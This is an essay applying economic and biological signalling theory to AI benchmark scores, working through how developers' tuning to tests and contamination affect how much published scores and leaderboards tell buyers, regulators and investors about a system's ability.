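# Costly signalling theory and the credibility of AI benchmark scores

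## Signals, benchmark scores and what makes a score informative

Signalling theory, developed in economics and biology, studies how those with a hidden quality can convince others that they have it. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, so it uses a visible signal, such as a degree. In the same way, a predator judges how fast a gazelle will run by how high it leaps. The theory sets out when such signals are a good guide to the hidden quality and when anybody could fake them.

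Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) are in the applicant's position. A developer knows much more than outsiders about how well its system, or model, works. To persuade them, it publishes scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. In signalling theory, the developer is the sender, and the receiver is whoever acts on the score, usually a buyer, an investor, a government or a rival. A signal is something the sender does or shows that changes what the receiver believes about a hidden quality. Here that quality is the system's ability, meaning how well it does across the whole range of tasks the benchmark stands in for. The case is awkward because the developer also builds the system and can train it for the test.

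### From training to a published score

Developers train a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing and code, much of it from the web. In post-training, it learns from narrower material: example answers, human judgements of which reply is better, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. Either stage can include material that matches or resembles a particular test. Test items on public web pages may end up in the pretraining collection, a problem known as contamination, and post-training can include as many practice problems in the style of the test as the developer is willing to pay for.

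*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a combination of test data and a metric (a rule that turns the system's outputs into a number), which a research community typically chooses as a shared way to compare systems. *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) describes similar conventions from the 1970s, under which researchers agreed on a prediction task, built it on public data, held back separate test data and scored the results automatically.

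In each task of SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, the system receives a real bug report or change request from an open-source software project and has to produce a patch, meaning a set of edits to the code (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). The report might be that a plotting library crashes when a chart has no data. The project's own test suite then runs on the patched code, and the patch passes or fails. A system that passes on 400 of 500 such tasks scores 80%.

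A leaderboard ranks many systems by their scores. Some leaderboards use a fixed set of questions, and others rely on human votes. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, anyone can submit a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous replies. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes it as the de facto standard for comparing systems. Other leaderboards use a composite index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. The version of the Intelligence Index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October combines nine benchmarks, with equal weight on knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. For 60% of the index, the test questions or their answers are private.

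### Three things a receiver may want to know

A system's natural score on a benchmark is the share of tasks it would have solved if its developer had done nothing aimed at that test. If the natural score is 62% and the developer publishes 80%, the inflation is 18 points. Nobody outside the company can observe the natural score, and the developer may not know it either, since it is hypothetical.

Tuning to the test is preparation that raises the score on one benchmark more than it raises ability, and not all preparation does this. A developer that trains its system on a wide variety of programming problems may gain ten points on SWE-bench and end up with a correspondingly better programmer. Training on near-copies of SWE-bench tasks may add the same ten points but improve the system's programming very little.

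How much the difference matters depends on whether the receiver wants to know how able a system is, which of two systems is better, or whether a system can do a given job. People often confuse these questions, and a score can be good evidence about one and nearly worthless for another.

Regulators often need to know a system's level of ability. Eriksson and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose systems pose systemic risks, and knowing that one system beats another doesn't help with that decision. Inflation misleads regulators directly here, because each point it adds to a score overstates the level by a point. Even an uninflated score is hard to interpret. A computer scientist interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) said of a well-known test of exam-style questions, "I do not understand what it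 means if MMLU is 68% or 72%".

If two developers each inflate their scores by ten points, both scores are wrong but the ranking is still right. However, a direct comparison requires scores on the same benchmark, and developers often report different ones. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted across 139 releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, so buyers had no other developer's score to compare.

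Shared leaderboards solve that problem but have another at the top, where the gaps between models are small. At launch, the new Artificial Analysis index scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, GPT-6 Astra at 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 55. *AI Cartography* (2026) compares leaderboard positions with positions on an estimate of general capability that filters out noise. The overall order held up fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (identical orders would give 1). About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of those in the top 1% did. So a leaderboard seems decent at sorting strong systems from weak ones but poor at identifying the best, which is the result that makes headlines.

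Fitness for a particular job is furthest from what most scores measure. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied purchases of access to AI systems and found that no system dominated across uses. Buyers who wanted programming chose systems close to the best available on benchmarks, while much lower-scoring systems dominated translation and role-play. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" (a human-filtered subset of SWE-bench, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since retired) and reorganizes a team around the system because of that score. Even if the score were not inflated, it would be weak grounds for that decision, because programmers do more than fix bugs from written reports. They also have to decide, for example, which of forty reports needs attention today.

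### Measuring what a score is worth as evidence

The informativeness of a score is how far it reduces the receiver's uncertainty about ability. Probability theory gives a simple way to put a number on it. Take a buyer who thinks a system is either able or weak, and learns that it has reached 80% on a benchmark. The buyer should update by this rule:

odds after the score = odds before × (chance that an able system reaches 80%) ÷ (chance that a weak system reaches 80%)

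The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If an able system reaches a score of 80% with probability 0.9 and a weak one does so with probability 0.3, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3. If the buyer started at even odds, the odds are now 3 to 1 that the system is able, a probability of 75%.

Now suppose developers of weak systems tune to the test, so that a weak system reaches 80% with probability 0.8. An able system still reaches it with probability 0.9, so the ratio falls to 0.9 ÷ 0.8. For the same published score, the odds that the system is able are now only 9 to 8, or about 53%, so the buyer learns almost nothing from it. Tuning able systems as well would help little, because even if they reached 80% every time, the ratio would be only 1 ÷ 0.8, or 5 to 4.

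If systems are equally likely to be able or weak, a buyer who must classify each one without a score gets half of them wrong. A buyer who calls a system able whenever it reaches 80% gets 20% wrong before the tuning, because 10% of able systems miss that score, 30% of weak ones reach it, and each group is half the total. After the tuning, the same buyer gets 45% wrong.

The starting odds matter too. If the buyer believed that only one system in ten was able, a ratio of 3 raises the probability to 25%, and a ratio of 9 to 8 raises it to only 11%. A receiver who had good reason to doubt a system should therefore remain doubtful after seeing an impressive score.

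Inflated scores can still be informative. If every developer added exactly ten points and every receiver knew it, receivers could subtract ten and lose no information. The buyer in the example loses out because tuning made weak systems look like able ones.

### Why developers care about their scores

This matters only if people act on scores. There is reasonably good evidence that scores affect publicity, suggestive evidence that they affect purchases, and little evidence that they affect investment.

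Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 chief information officers in 15 industries for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which is an interested party. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* reports that companies increasingly use outside benchmarks, including Arena's, as an "initial filter", and that buyers then run their own trials and ask their employees. Scores therefore matter more than they may seem to, because a system that misses the shortlist never reaches the trial that would reveal its real quality.

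A sender can gain a lot from a higher score. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, a later survey for Andreessen Horowitz, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) put average yearly spending on language models at about $7 million per company and expected it to reach $11.6 million within the year. Andreessen Horowitz owns a stake in OpenAI and did not sample companies at random, so the figures probably describe keen adopters better than large companies in general.

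Researchers who choose systems for their own work are warier. All eight whom Sadeghi et al. interviewed distrusted leaderboards, and seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues. Sadeghi et al. conclude that people still use rankings as "weak priors" to narrow the search, which is a sensible use of a signal with a low likelihood ratio. But the sample is tiny, and the conclusion goes slightly beyond the interviews, since five of the eight had barely heard of leaderboards and only three described using one as a filter.

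Sales data cover far more decisions. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) used weekly records from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch AI systems by changing a line of text. They estimated each system's capability from its benchmark results. After allowing for price, speed and developer, an advantage of one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) in capability was associated with a market share about fifteen times as large. A system at the frontier lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, mostly to newer rivals. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, which likely switch more slowly.

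The fifteenfold figure does not show that buyers reward a higher published score, because the same pattern would appear if no buyer ever looked at a benchmark, so long as benchmarks track something that buyers notice in use. Caoui (2025) offers some evidence that they do. In randomized comparisons where people judged pairs of replies, the systems whose replies they preferred tended to have high benchmark scores. The distinction matters to a developer deciding whether to tune, because tuning is worthwhile if buyers respond to the score itself, but does little more than get the system through the filter if they respond to the ability behind it.

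The link between benchmark scores and investment is looser still. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that shares with high exposure to AI outperformed those with low exposure in the days around 29 releases by leading developers. However, the study does not separate the effect of new scores from that of the new prices and products that accompany a release. The link is more direct in two historical cases. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how poor results on a speech benchmark run by the US military's research agency in 1987 helped to bring on a long shortage of AI funding, and how a neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 ended it.

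A score's effect is clearest in publicity. When the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model topped Arena's ranking for front-end coding (the visible part of websites and apps). In *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*, an Associated Press report, O'Brien (2026) cited that ranking near the top of the story, next to a remark by Arena's chief executive that this "may be the single biggest release of the year". An analyst in the same story called the reaction overblown. Developers choose which scores to publish with such coverage in mind. Baack and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks in launch announcements work mainly as market positioning.

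### Costless claims and costly displays

A developer can also claim that its new system is the most capable in the world. Such a claim, which economists call cheap talk, is equally easy to make whether or not it is true, so if receivers believed it, every developer would make it. Able and weak developers would then be equally likely to make the claim, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the claim would not change a receiver's odds that the developer is able.

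A score seems more informative than that because somebody has to produce a system that passes the tests, which can be expensive. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. But expense alone proves little. If the developer of a weak system could reach the same score for the same money, and the stakes were high enough, both developers would pay, and the receiver's ratio would be 1 again. For the score to be informative, its cost must differ between developers of able and weak systems, which is the central condition in the economist Michael Spence's model of education and hiring.

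It is not obvious whether benchmark scores meet that condition. Ability and skill at tuning both make a high score less costly to reach, and a receiver who sees only the score cannot tell which produced it. The question is therefore under what conditions a high score still costs the developer of a weaker system more than it is worth, when developers can train their systems for the test on which receivers will judge them.

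## How a difference in cost keeps a signal honest

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined an employer who hires from two groups of people. A member of the first group is worth 1 to the employer and a member of the second is worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart when hiring. Applicants can acquire education beforehand. Spence assumed that y units of education cost a member of the first group y and a member of the second only y/2, counting time and effort as well as money. He also assumed that education does not make anyone more productive.

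Suppose the employer believes that everyone with at least y* units of education belongs to the more productive group, and so pays them 2 and everyone else 1. Stopping short of y* brings no reward, and going beyond it brings no more, so each applicant chooses either no education or exactly y*. A less productive applicant will choose none if 1 > 2 − y*, that is, if y* is more than 1. A more productive applicant will choose y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1, that is, if y* is less than 2. If y* is between 1 and 2, then, only the more productive get the education, and the employer's belief is correct. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which senders of different quality send different signals, so that the signal reveals quality.

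The outcome is stable because the employer's experience keeps confirming its beliefs. Those beliefs determine the wages it offers, and the wages determine who gets an education. The employer then learns how productive the new workers are and revises its beliefs if necessary. In Spence's model, a degree remains informative through this process even though it teaches nothing. Its value as evidence comes entirely from differential cost, the condition that a given signal costs a weaker sender more than a stronger one.

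### Two developers and a benchmark

The same arithmetic applies to benchmark scores. Suppose one developer has a strong system and another has a weak one, and either would gain $10 million in contracts by convincing buyers that its system is strong. Both can score 50% without special effort. Each additional percentage point costs the strong developer $400,000 and the weak one $1 million, because the weak developer needs more computing and more failed attempts for the same gain. As in Spence's example, raising the score does not change which system is stronger.

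Buyers believe that a system is strong if it scores at least T points above 50%. The weak developer stays out if T × 1 is more than 10, and the strong one takes part if T × 0.4 is less than 10. The threshold therefore separates them if

10 ÷ 1 < T < 10 ÷ 0.4, or 10 < T < 25.

If buyers look for a score of 65%, the weak developer would have to pay 15 to gain 10, so it does not try. The strong developer pays 6 and makes a net gain of 4.

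Economists call the general form of this requirement the single-crossing condition. If C(s, q) is the cost to a sender of quality q of reaching score s, the condition is that the cost of one more point, ∂C/∂s, falls as q rises. The name comes from a graph with the score on the horizontal axis and the reward on the vertical axis. Each developer has a line through all the combinations of score and reward that are exactly as good for it as doing nothing. The weak developer's line climbs by 1 per point and the strong developer's by 0.4, so the lines can cross only once. The strong developer would accept the offers between the two lines and the weak one would refuse them, so a good threshold is one of these offers.

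The condition applies to the cost of an additional point, not to total spending. In the example, the strong developer spends 6 and the weak one spends nothing, even though points cost the strong developer less.

Raising the threshold within the range does not help buyers. Spence remarked that a higher requirement improves the sorting "not one bit". Moving T from 11 to 24 raises the strong developer's cost from 4.4 to 9.6, and buyers learn nothing more. The strong developer may even be better off without the benchmark. If half of all developers are strong and buyers can't tell which, each developer might get half the value of a good reputation, or 5. Once T is above 12.5, the strong developer keeps less than that after paying for its score.

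A difference in cost does not guarantee that buyers learn anything, either. Suppose buyers assume that a developer with no published score is weak, and that one with a published score of at least 54% is equally likely to be strong or weak. Publishing such a score then gains either developer 5. It costs the weak developer 4 and the strong one 1.6, so both publish and buyers know no more than before. Spence noted that job requirements can persist in this way while conveying no information. The same could well be true of a benchmark that every developer reports because leaving it out would look bad.

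There must also be enough possible signals in the right cost range. In Spence's example, education comes only in amounts of one or three units. One unit costs too little to deter the less productive group, and three units cost too much for the more productive group. Benchmarks have a similar problem near the top of the scale. If both developers could reach 92% without effort, only 8 points would remain, and even a perfect score would not cost the weak developer enough to deter it.

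Now let the weak developer tune to the test, so that each point becomes cheaper for it. The strong developer's cost stays at 0.4.

| Cost per point to the weak developer | Thresholds that separate the two |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 25 |
| 0.8 | 12.5 to 25 |
| 0.5 | 20 to 25 |
| 0.4 | 25 only |
| 0.3 | none |

When the weak developer's cost falls to 0.4 per point, the range has shrunk to a single value, and even there separation depends on chance, since both developers do equally well whether they take part or not. Buyers who keep looking for 65% start to mistake the weak developer for a strong one much earlier, once its cost falls below about 0.67, because 15 points then cost it less than 10. At a cost of 0.3, the weak developer is willing to add more points than the strong one, so a threshold of 30 points would attract only the weak developer.

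### Handicaps in biology

Biologists faced a similar puzzle in explaining why peahens prefer males with long trains, which seem to make them easier to catch. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, trace the best-known explanation to the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi. He proposed in 1975 that the danger makes the train a reliable sign of a male's strength, because a weaker male would probably not have survived with one. Zahavi called such traits handicaps and later generalized the idea: "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly".

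Critics doubted that natural selection would favour such a handicap. John Maynard Smith pointed out that the offspring of a female who chooses such a male may inherit the handicap along with the good genes, so it was not obvious that she gains overall. Richard Dawkins objected that, by Zahavi's logic, selection should favour males with one leg and one eye. Several early mathematical models of the 1975 proposal failed to support it. In 1977 Zahavi proposed a different idea, that males adjust the size of the display to what their condition allows, and this version fared much better.

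Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, supplied the mathematics. Each male has a true quality q, which females cannot see, and chooses a level of advertising a. Females infer a perceived quality p from the advertising. A male's fitness, roughly his expected reproductive success, depends on all three and is written w(a, p, q). With w₁ for the change in fitness from a little more advertising and w₂ for the change from a little more perceived quality, Grafen's conditions are:

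w₁ < 0, w₂ > 0, and w₁/w₂ strictly increasing in q.

In words, advertising is costly, a better reputation is valuable, and better males give up less for each bit of reputation they gain by advertising. The ratio in the third condition is negative because w₁ is negative, so "increasing" means that the ratio moves towards zero as quality rises and the cost shrinks relative to the benefit. This is the single-crossing condition again. In the example of the two developers, let p be the probability buyers assign to a system being strong. A developer's payoff is then 10p minus the cost of its points, and the ratio is −1 ÷ 10 for the weak developer and −0.4 ÷ 10 for the strong one.

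Grafen worked through an example in which a male's fitness is w = pʳqᵃ. Here p is his reputation among females, r reflects how choosy they are, a is his level of advertising, and q is his chance of survival at the minimum level, a = 1. Doubling the advertising to a = 2 cuts the survival of a male with q = 0.8 from 80% to 64%, a loss of a fifth. For a male with q = 0.4, it cuts survival from 40% to 16%, a loss of three fifths. Both would gain equally from the same proportional improvement in reputation, so the better male can advertise more before the loss in survival outweighs the gain. The ratio w₁/w₂, which divides the marginal effect of advertising on fitness by that of reputation, is (p/r) × ln q, which rises with q.

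Setting r to 3 is roughly like having each female pick the best of four males. If the worst male has q = 0.2, then in Grafen's solution the male with q = 0.4 advertises at a level of about 2.7 and the male with q = 0.8 at about 6.9. The male with q = 0.8 then has a 21% chance of survival, barely above the worst male's 20%, but he makes up for it by attracting more mates. Females still infer every male's quality exactly.

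In this solution, males advertise more when females are fussier, and developers would plausibly do the same when the stakes are higher. Males also have to advertise more when the worst male is of lower quality, because each has to outdo the one just below. If the worst male had q = 0.1 instead of 0.2, the male with q = 0.8 would have to advertise at about 8.0 to convey the same quality. The arrival of many very weak developers might similarly raise the scores that strong developers need.

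Grafen proved that if the conditions hold, a stable signalling system exists. He also proved the converse, that in any stable system where better males advertise more and gain from a better reputation, the advertising must be honest and costly, and each increase in advertising must cost worse males more. He suggested that the model could also apply to a leaping antelope, which loses some speed with each high jump and risks more if it is slow, but he left it to field evidence whether that is why antelopes leap. He concluded that Zahavi's main claims were right and that persuasive signalling "necessarily involves waste".

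### What a cheat would have to pay

That last conclusion goes too far. If the weak developer's cost returns to 1 per point and the strong developer's cost falls to zero, the strong developer will meet any threshold, while the weak one will still stay out whenever T is above 10. The upper limit of 25 disappears, and only the benchmark's maximum score limits the range. A score of 65% now costs the strong developer nothing, but it is just as good evidence as when it cost 6, because the weak developer would still have to pay 15. It would be equally good evidence if the strong developer made money on every point, for instance because the same work also improved a product it sells.

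Suppose instead that each point costs either developer 1, and that buyers trust any score of 59% or more. Both developers will pay 9 to gain 10. Reaching that score is expensive for both, but buyers learn nothing from it.

The biologists Peter Hurd, Thomas Getty, Szabolcs Számadó, Michael Lachmann and Carl Bergstrom, some with colleagues, worked out this correction to the handicap principle in models published between 1995 and 2002. In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) sum it up by saying that the cost to an honest sender at equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. Honesty depends on whether a cheat would lose more than it gained.

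The zero-cost example is slightly too easy, since the strong developer has nobody better to imitate. Where quality comes in many grades, every sender except the best must find it costly to go beyond its own honest signal. Its total bill at the honest signal can still be zero. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved this for a broad class of models in which a sender asks a receiver for some amount z of a resource, such as food. The receiver would want to give ẑ to a sender of that quality, and the sender gets a benefit B(z). The question is what else must affect the sender's fitness if ẑ is to be the best amount to ask for. Where benefits and costs add up, the answer is a function T of the form

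T = D(q) − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …, with ε > 0.

B′ and B″ are the slope and curvature of the benefit. Near ẑ, the second and third terms cancel the sender's gain from asking for a little more and leave a small loss, ε(z − ẑ)², for asking for too much or too little. The first term, D(q), is the gain or loss to an honest sender. It does not depend on what the sender asks for, so it does not affect the best request, and it can be positive, zero or negative.

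Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested the idea on people. They randomly assigned players to be senders or receivers, and senders to be of high or low quality. A sender could ask for a resource with a weak or a strong signal, and the receiver could grant or refuse it. Depending on the version, high-quality senders paid to use the strong signal, used it free, or were paid to use it. The experimenters separately varied whether switching to the strong signal had no net consequences, left all senders worse off by the same amount, or hurt low-quality senders more. Signals were honest whenever low-quality senders had more to lose, even when high-quality senders made money from the signal. Costly signals without that difference were not honest. This is a direct test of the logic, but because the experimenters set the payoffs, it cannot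 show how often such payoffs occur outside the laboratory.

### What is left of the handicap principle

Penn and Számadó argue that biologists should abandon the handicap principle and that Grafen misinterpreted his 1990 model. In that model, each male invests in signalling at the level that serves him best, and better males get a greater return on their investment. Penn and Számadó therefore consider the investment efficient, whereas Grafen considered it wasteful.

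Számadó, Zachar and Penn propose replacing costs with trade-offs. A sender faces a trade-off when it cannot have more of one thing without giving up some of another, as when a larger train brings a peacock more mates but a shorter life. They argue that when sender and receiver have conflicting interests, trade-offs that differ between senders are necessary and sufficient for honest signals. If every sender faced the same trade-off, all would choose the same signal.

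One advantage of this formulation is that it covers differences in benefit. Suppose points cost both developers 1. The strong developer's customers stay, so convincing them is worth 25. The weak developer's customers leave once they have used the system for a while, so convincing them is worth only 10. Thresholds between 10 and 25 separate the two, exactly as before, although a given score costs both the same. (Penalties for false claims can create a difference of this kind too.)

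The claim of necessity looks sound, but it applies only where interests conflict. Grafen noted that worker bees from the same hive can exchange information without costly signals because none of them gains by misleading the others. The claim does apply to a developer that gains from overrating its own system.

A difference in cost is not always enough to keep a signal honest. Spence showed that it achieves nothing if the available signals are too few or too coarse. The difference may also be too small to deter all cheating. Számadó, Zachar and Penn describe such a case, the hybrid equilibrium, in which low-quality senders cheat some of the time and receivers believe them some of the time.

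Suppose again that each point costs the weak developer 1 and the strong developer 0.4, and that buyers look for a score of 58%, which the weak developer can reach for 8. One developer in four is strong, and a buyer signs a contract only if the developer is at least as likely to be strong as weak. In one equilibrium, every strong developer and a third of the weak ones reach 58%, and buyers sign with a high scorer four times out of five. A weak developer expects to gain 8 from a high score and pays 8 to reach it, so it has no reason to change its behaviour. Half of the high scorers are strong, so buyers have no reason to change theirs. A high score is useful evidence because it raises the probability that a system is strong from 25% to 50%, but it is far from proof.

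Defenders of the handicap principle reply that the modern theory does not need the position its critics attack. In a 2014 paper quoted by Számadó, Zachar and Penn, Jay Biernaskie and colleagues wrote that the fundamental idea is "the potential cost of faking", and that it applies equally to signals that cost honest senders very little. In *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018) suggest that many extravagant traits may have increased with quality before any receiver paid attention to them. They also argue that costly handicaps and effectively cost-free signals both follow from one general theory, and that the crucial difference is how the traits started out. Hurd, in an encyclopedia entry on honest signals, likewise distinguishes Grafen's models, which have wide support, from Zahavi's broader claims, which have been received much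 less favourably.

The two sides therefore agree on the mechanism, and much of their dispute is about which theory deserves credit for it. The critics are still right to object to the terminology. Fromhage (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, observes that Zahavi used "handicap" for several distinct ideas, some incompatible with Darwinian logic. The confusion also affected research. According to Penn and Számadó, biologists spent decades measuring the costs of signalling for honest animals, and very few tried to test Grafen's conditions. Measuring how much energy a healthy peacock puts into its train does not show what the same train would cost a sick one.

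### What an expensive display proves

To judge whether OpenAI's ARC-AGI score shows that its system was capable, the receiver needs to know whether a developer with a weaker system would have had to pay more for the same score than it would have brought in. The computing bill that OpenAI reportedly ran up is not in itself evidence of capability. If a developer with a weaker system could not have reached the score for ten times the money, the score is strong evidence, and it would be just as strong if OpenAI had spent nothing.

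A benchmark score that cost little to achieve may still be credible. A small laboratory that gets a high score with little effort may have an excellent system, or it may have found an easy way to tune to the test. The cost of the same score to a weaker developer would distinguish these cases, but it is hard to observe because developers who would have had to pay too much never publish the score.

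### Inflation that receivers can discount

Suppose a new way of tuning to the test halves the cost of a point for both developers, to 0.5 and 0.2. The thresholds that separate them now range from 20 to 50 points instead of 10 to 25, so buyers who required a score of 65% can require 80%. The strong developer still pays 6, the weak one still doesn't try to reach the threshold, and buyers learn as much as before. Similarly, in Grafen's model, all but the worst males advertise more than they need to, and females, who know how males behave, still infer every male's quality correctly.

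This works only if buyers know that costs have fallen. Those who still look for 65% will accept both developers, because 15 points now cost the weak one only 7.5. A rise in the stakes has the same effect. If a good reputation becomes worth 20 and costs stay at 1 and 0.4 per point, the range again becomes 20 to 50 points, and a threshold of 65% no longer keeps the weak developer out. Spence's employer would eventually discover such a change by seeing how new workers perform. Buyers of AI systems have less time to do so, because Zhang and colleagues found that newer rivals quickly displace frontier systems. Developers may find new ways to raise a score before buyers have learned what it is worth.

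Buyers permanently lose information when points become less costly and the two developers' costs become equal, as in the table. If both costs are 0.4, no rule for reading scores can distinguish the developers, however well buyers understand what has happened. Buyers also lose information if the cost of points falls for only some developers, for reasons that have little to do with ability. Grafen considered a population with a second group of males who advertise at much lower cost than others of the same quality. Females cannot tell which group a male belongs to, so they have to judge him by the average quality of all males who advertise at his level. Grafen wrote that such cheats "impose a kind of tax on the meaning of the signal" and disrupt the whole system if they have too much impact. Developers create the same problem for buyers when they differ in tuning ability, meaning how much it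 costs each of them to raise a score by tuning.

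## What happens when some developers are better at tuning to the test

In *Muddled Information* (2019), Frankel and Kartik modelled senders who differ in two hidden ways. For benchmarks, these are a developer's natural score and its tuning ability. Receivers want to know the natural score but see only the published one, which depends on both. Frankel and Kartik had credit scores, school tests and web searches in mind. For example, a website may come top of a search because it is relevant or because its owner knows how search engines rank pages.

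### How two hidden qualities become one score

Write η for the natural score, γ for tuning ability and x for the published score. In slides for a follow-up paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2020) give as their leading example a sender that chooses x to maximize

s × η̂(x) − (x − η)²/γ.

Here η̂(x) is the natural score that receivers infer from x, and s, the stakes, is what each point of that estimate is worth to the developer. The second term is the cost of tuning. It is zero for a developer that publishes its natural score, grows with the square of the inflation, and is smaller for a developer with more tuning ability.

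Suppose receivers raise their estimate by β points for each additional point published. One more point then earns the developer sβ and costs it 2(x − η)/γ. The developer keeps tuning until the two are equal, which gives

x = η + kγ, where k = sβ/2.

The inflation is kγ. All developers face the same incentive, k, but they differ in γ.

Suppose a stronger developer has a natural score of 70 and a tuning ability of 5, and a weaker one has a natural score of 60 and a tuning ability of 15. At k = 1, both publish 75, and buyers can't tell them apart. At k = 2, the stronger developer publishes 80 and the weaker one 90, so the ranking is backwards.

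Buyers cannot fix this by asking for a higher score, because above 75, where they look for the best systems, each further point costs the weaker developer less than the stronger one. Spence's model requires the opposite. A threshold of 80 still favours the stronger developer, who reaches it at a cost of 20, compared with about 27 for the weaker one. But reaching 90 costs the stronger developer 80 and the weaker one 60.

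### How much information is left

Now suppose there are many developers, and that tuning ability is unrelated to natural score. The variance of a quantity is the square of its standard deviation, and the variances of unrelated quantities add up, so

var(x) = var(η) + k² var(γ).

The share of the variation in published scores that reflects natural scores is therefore

var(η) / (var(η) + k² var(γ)).

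If the standard deviation is 10 for natural scores and 5 for tuning ability, the variances are 100 and 25. The natural scores' share of the total variance is then 100 ÷ 125 = 0.8 at k = 1, 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5 at k = 2, and 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2 at k = 4.

| Strength of the incentive, k | Share that reflects natural scores | Typical error in estimating a natural score | Chance that the higher of two scores belongs to the better system |
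|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 4.5 points | 85% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 7.1 points | 75% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 8.9 points | 65% |

Without any score, the typical error would be 10 points and the chance of picking the better system would be 50%. The last column assumes that both qualities follow a bell curve, and "better" means a higher natural score. At k = 4, a buyer who studies the scores is only slightly better informed about a system's natural score than one who ignores them.

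The leading systems are harder to tell apart because their natural scores are closer together. If the standard deviation among them is 3 points instead of 10, and they differ in tuning ability as much as other developers do, the share at k = 1 is 9 ÷ 34, or about 0.26. Tuning can therefore make comparisons among the best systems unreliable even when the same amount does little harm to comparisons of strong systems with weak ones.

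As the incentive grows, the score increasingly measures tuning ability, which accounts for four fifths of the variation at k = 4. Frankel and Kartik prove under more general assumptions that higher stakes make the signal more informative about gaming ability and less informative about the natural action. Some receivers might not mind. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in the finished version of *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, note that a college may value a student's skill at studying for tests, since it could help in later courses. Similarly, a company hiring a developer to adapt a system to a single narrow task may have good reason to choose one that is good at tuning.

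Most investors presumably would mind. Economists have begun to study how benchmarks affect funding, for instance in Chan's *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation* (2026). In the muddled-information model, suppose an investor backs the 10% of developers with the highest published scores. At k = 1, their natural scores are on average about 16 points above the mean. At k = 4, their natural scores are only about 8 points above it, or 0.8 standard deviations, but their tuning ability is almost 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the investor has mostly selected good tuners. If those developers spend some of the money on more tuning, the next round of scores will be harder to interpret.

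### Why equal tuning does no harm

The formula for the share does not include average tuning ability. If every developer has a tuning ability of 10, then at k = 4 each adds 40 points to its score, which informed receivers can subtract. The variance of γ is zero, so the share is 1. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, derives the same result for senders who can distort several features at once.

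If half the developers instead add 20 points and the other half add nothing, whatever their natural scores, average inflation is only 10 points. But its standard deviation is also 10 points, so the share falls to 0.5. Buyers would be better off if everyone added 40 points. To judge how misleading benchmark scores are, a buyer therefore needs to know both the average inflation and how much it varies between developers.

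Receivers who knew each developer's tuning ability could therefore undo the damage by subtracting a different amount from each score. They might learn how much to subtract from experience. A buyer who has found three times that one company's systems do worse in use than expected from their scores should discount the fourth score more heavily than a rival's. The model leaves out this learning because each sender acts only once. It therefore overstates the problem for developers with long records, though perhaps not for a start-up's first release.

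Combining benchmarks helps only if a developer's tuning ability varies between them. Suppose k is 2 on each of four benchmarks, a system would get the same natural score on all of them, and a developer's tuning ability on one is unrelated to its ability on the others. Averaging the four scores cuts the variance due to tuning from 100 to 25 and raises the share from 0.5 to 0.8. But if the same developers are equally good at tuning to all four, the average is no more informative than a single score. The second case seems more realistic when developers differ mainly in money and computing power, which they can spend on any benchmark.

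A developer may not need to tune to every part of a combined test. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats the data sets in a leaderboard as voters and the competing models as candidates. Training a model on some of the data sets is like bribing voters, and the researchers calculate the smallest fraction of tasks that would put a given model on top. In the worst case, no efficient algorithm can find the smallest set of tasks. This offers limited protection, because a developer can also win with a larger set.

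### Why a larger audience can make a score less informative

So far k has been a given number, but it depends on the receivers as well as the stakes. When tuning ability is unrelated to natural score, each published point moves the best estimate by the share. At k = 2, for example, a score that is 10 points higher should raise a buyer's estimate by 5. So β equals the share, and the stakes that produce a given k are 2k divided by the share. They are 2.5 for k = 1, 8 for k = 2 and 40 for k = 4. The stakes have to rise sixteenfold to make the incentive four times as strong, because buyers become more sceptical as the incentive grows, so each published point brings the developer less.

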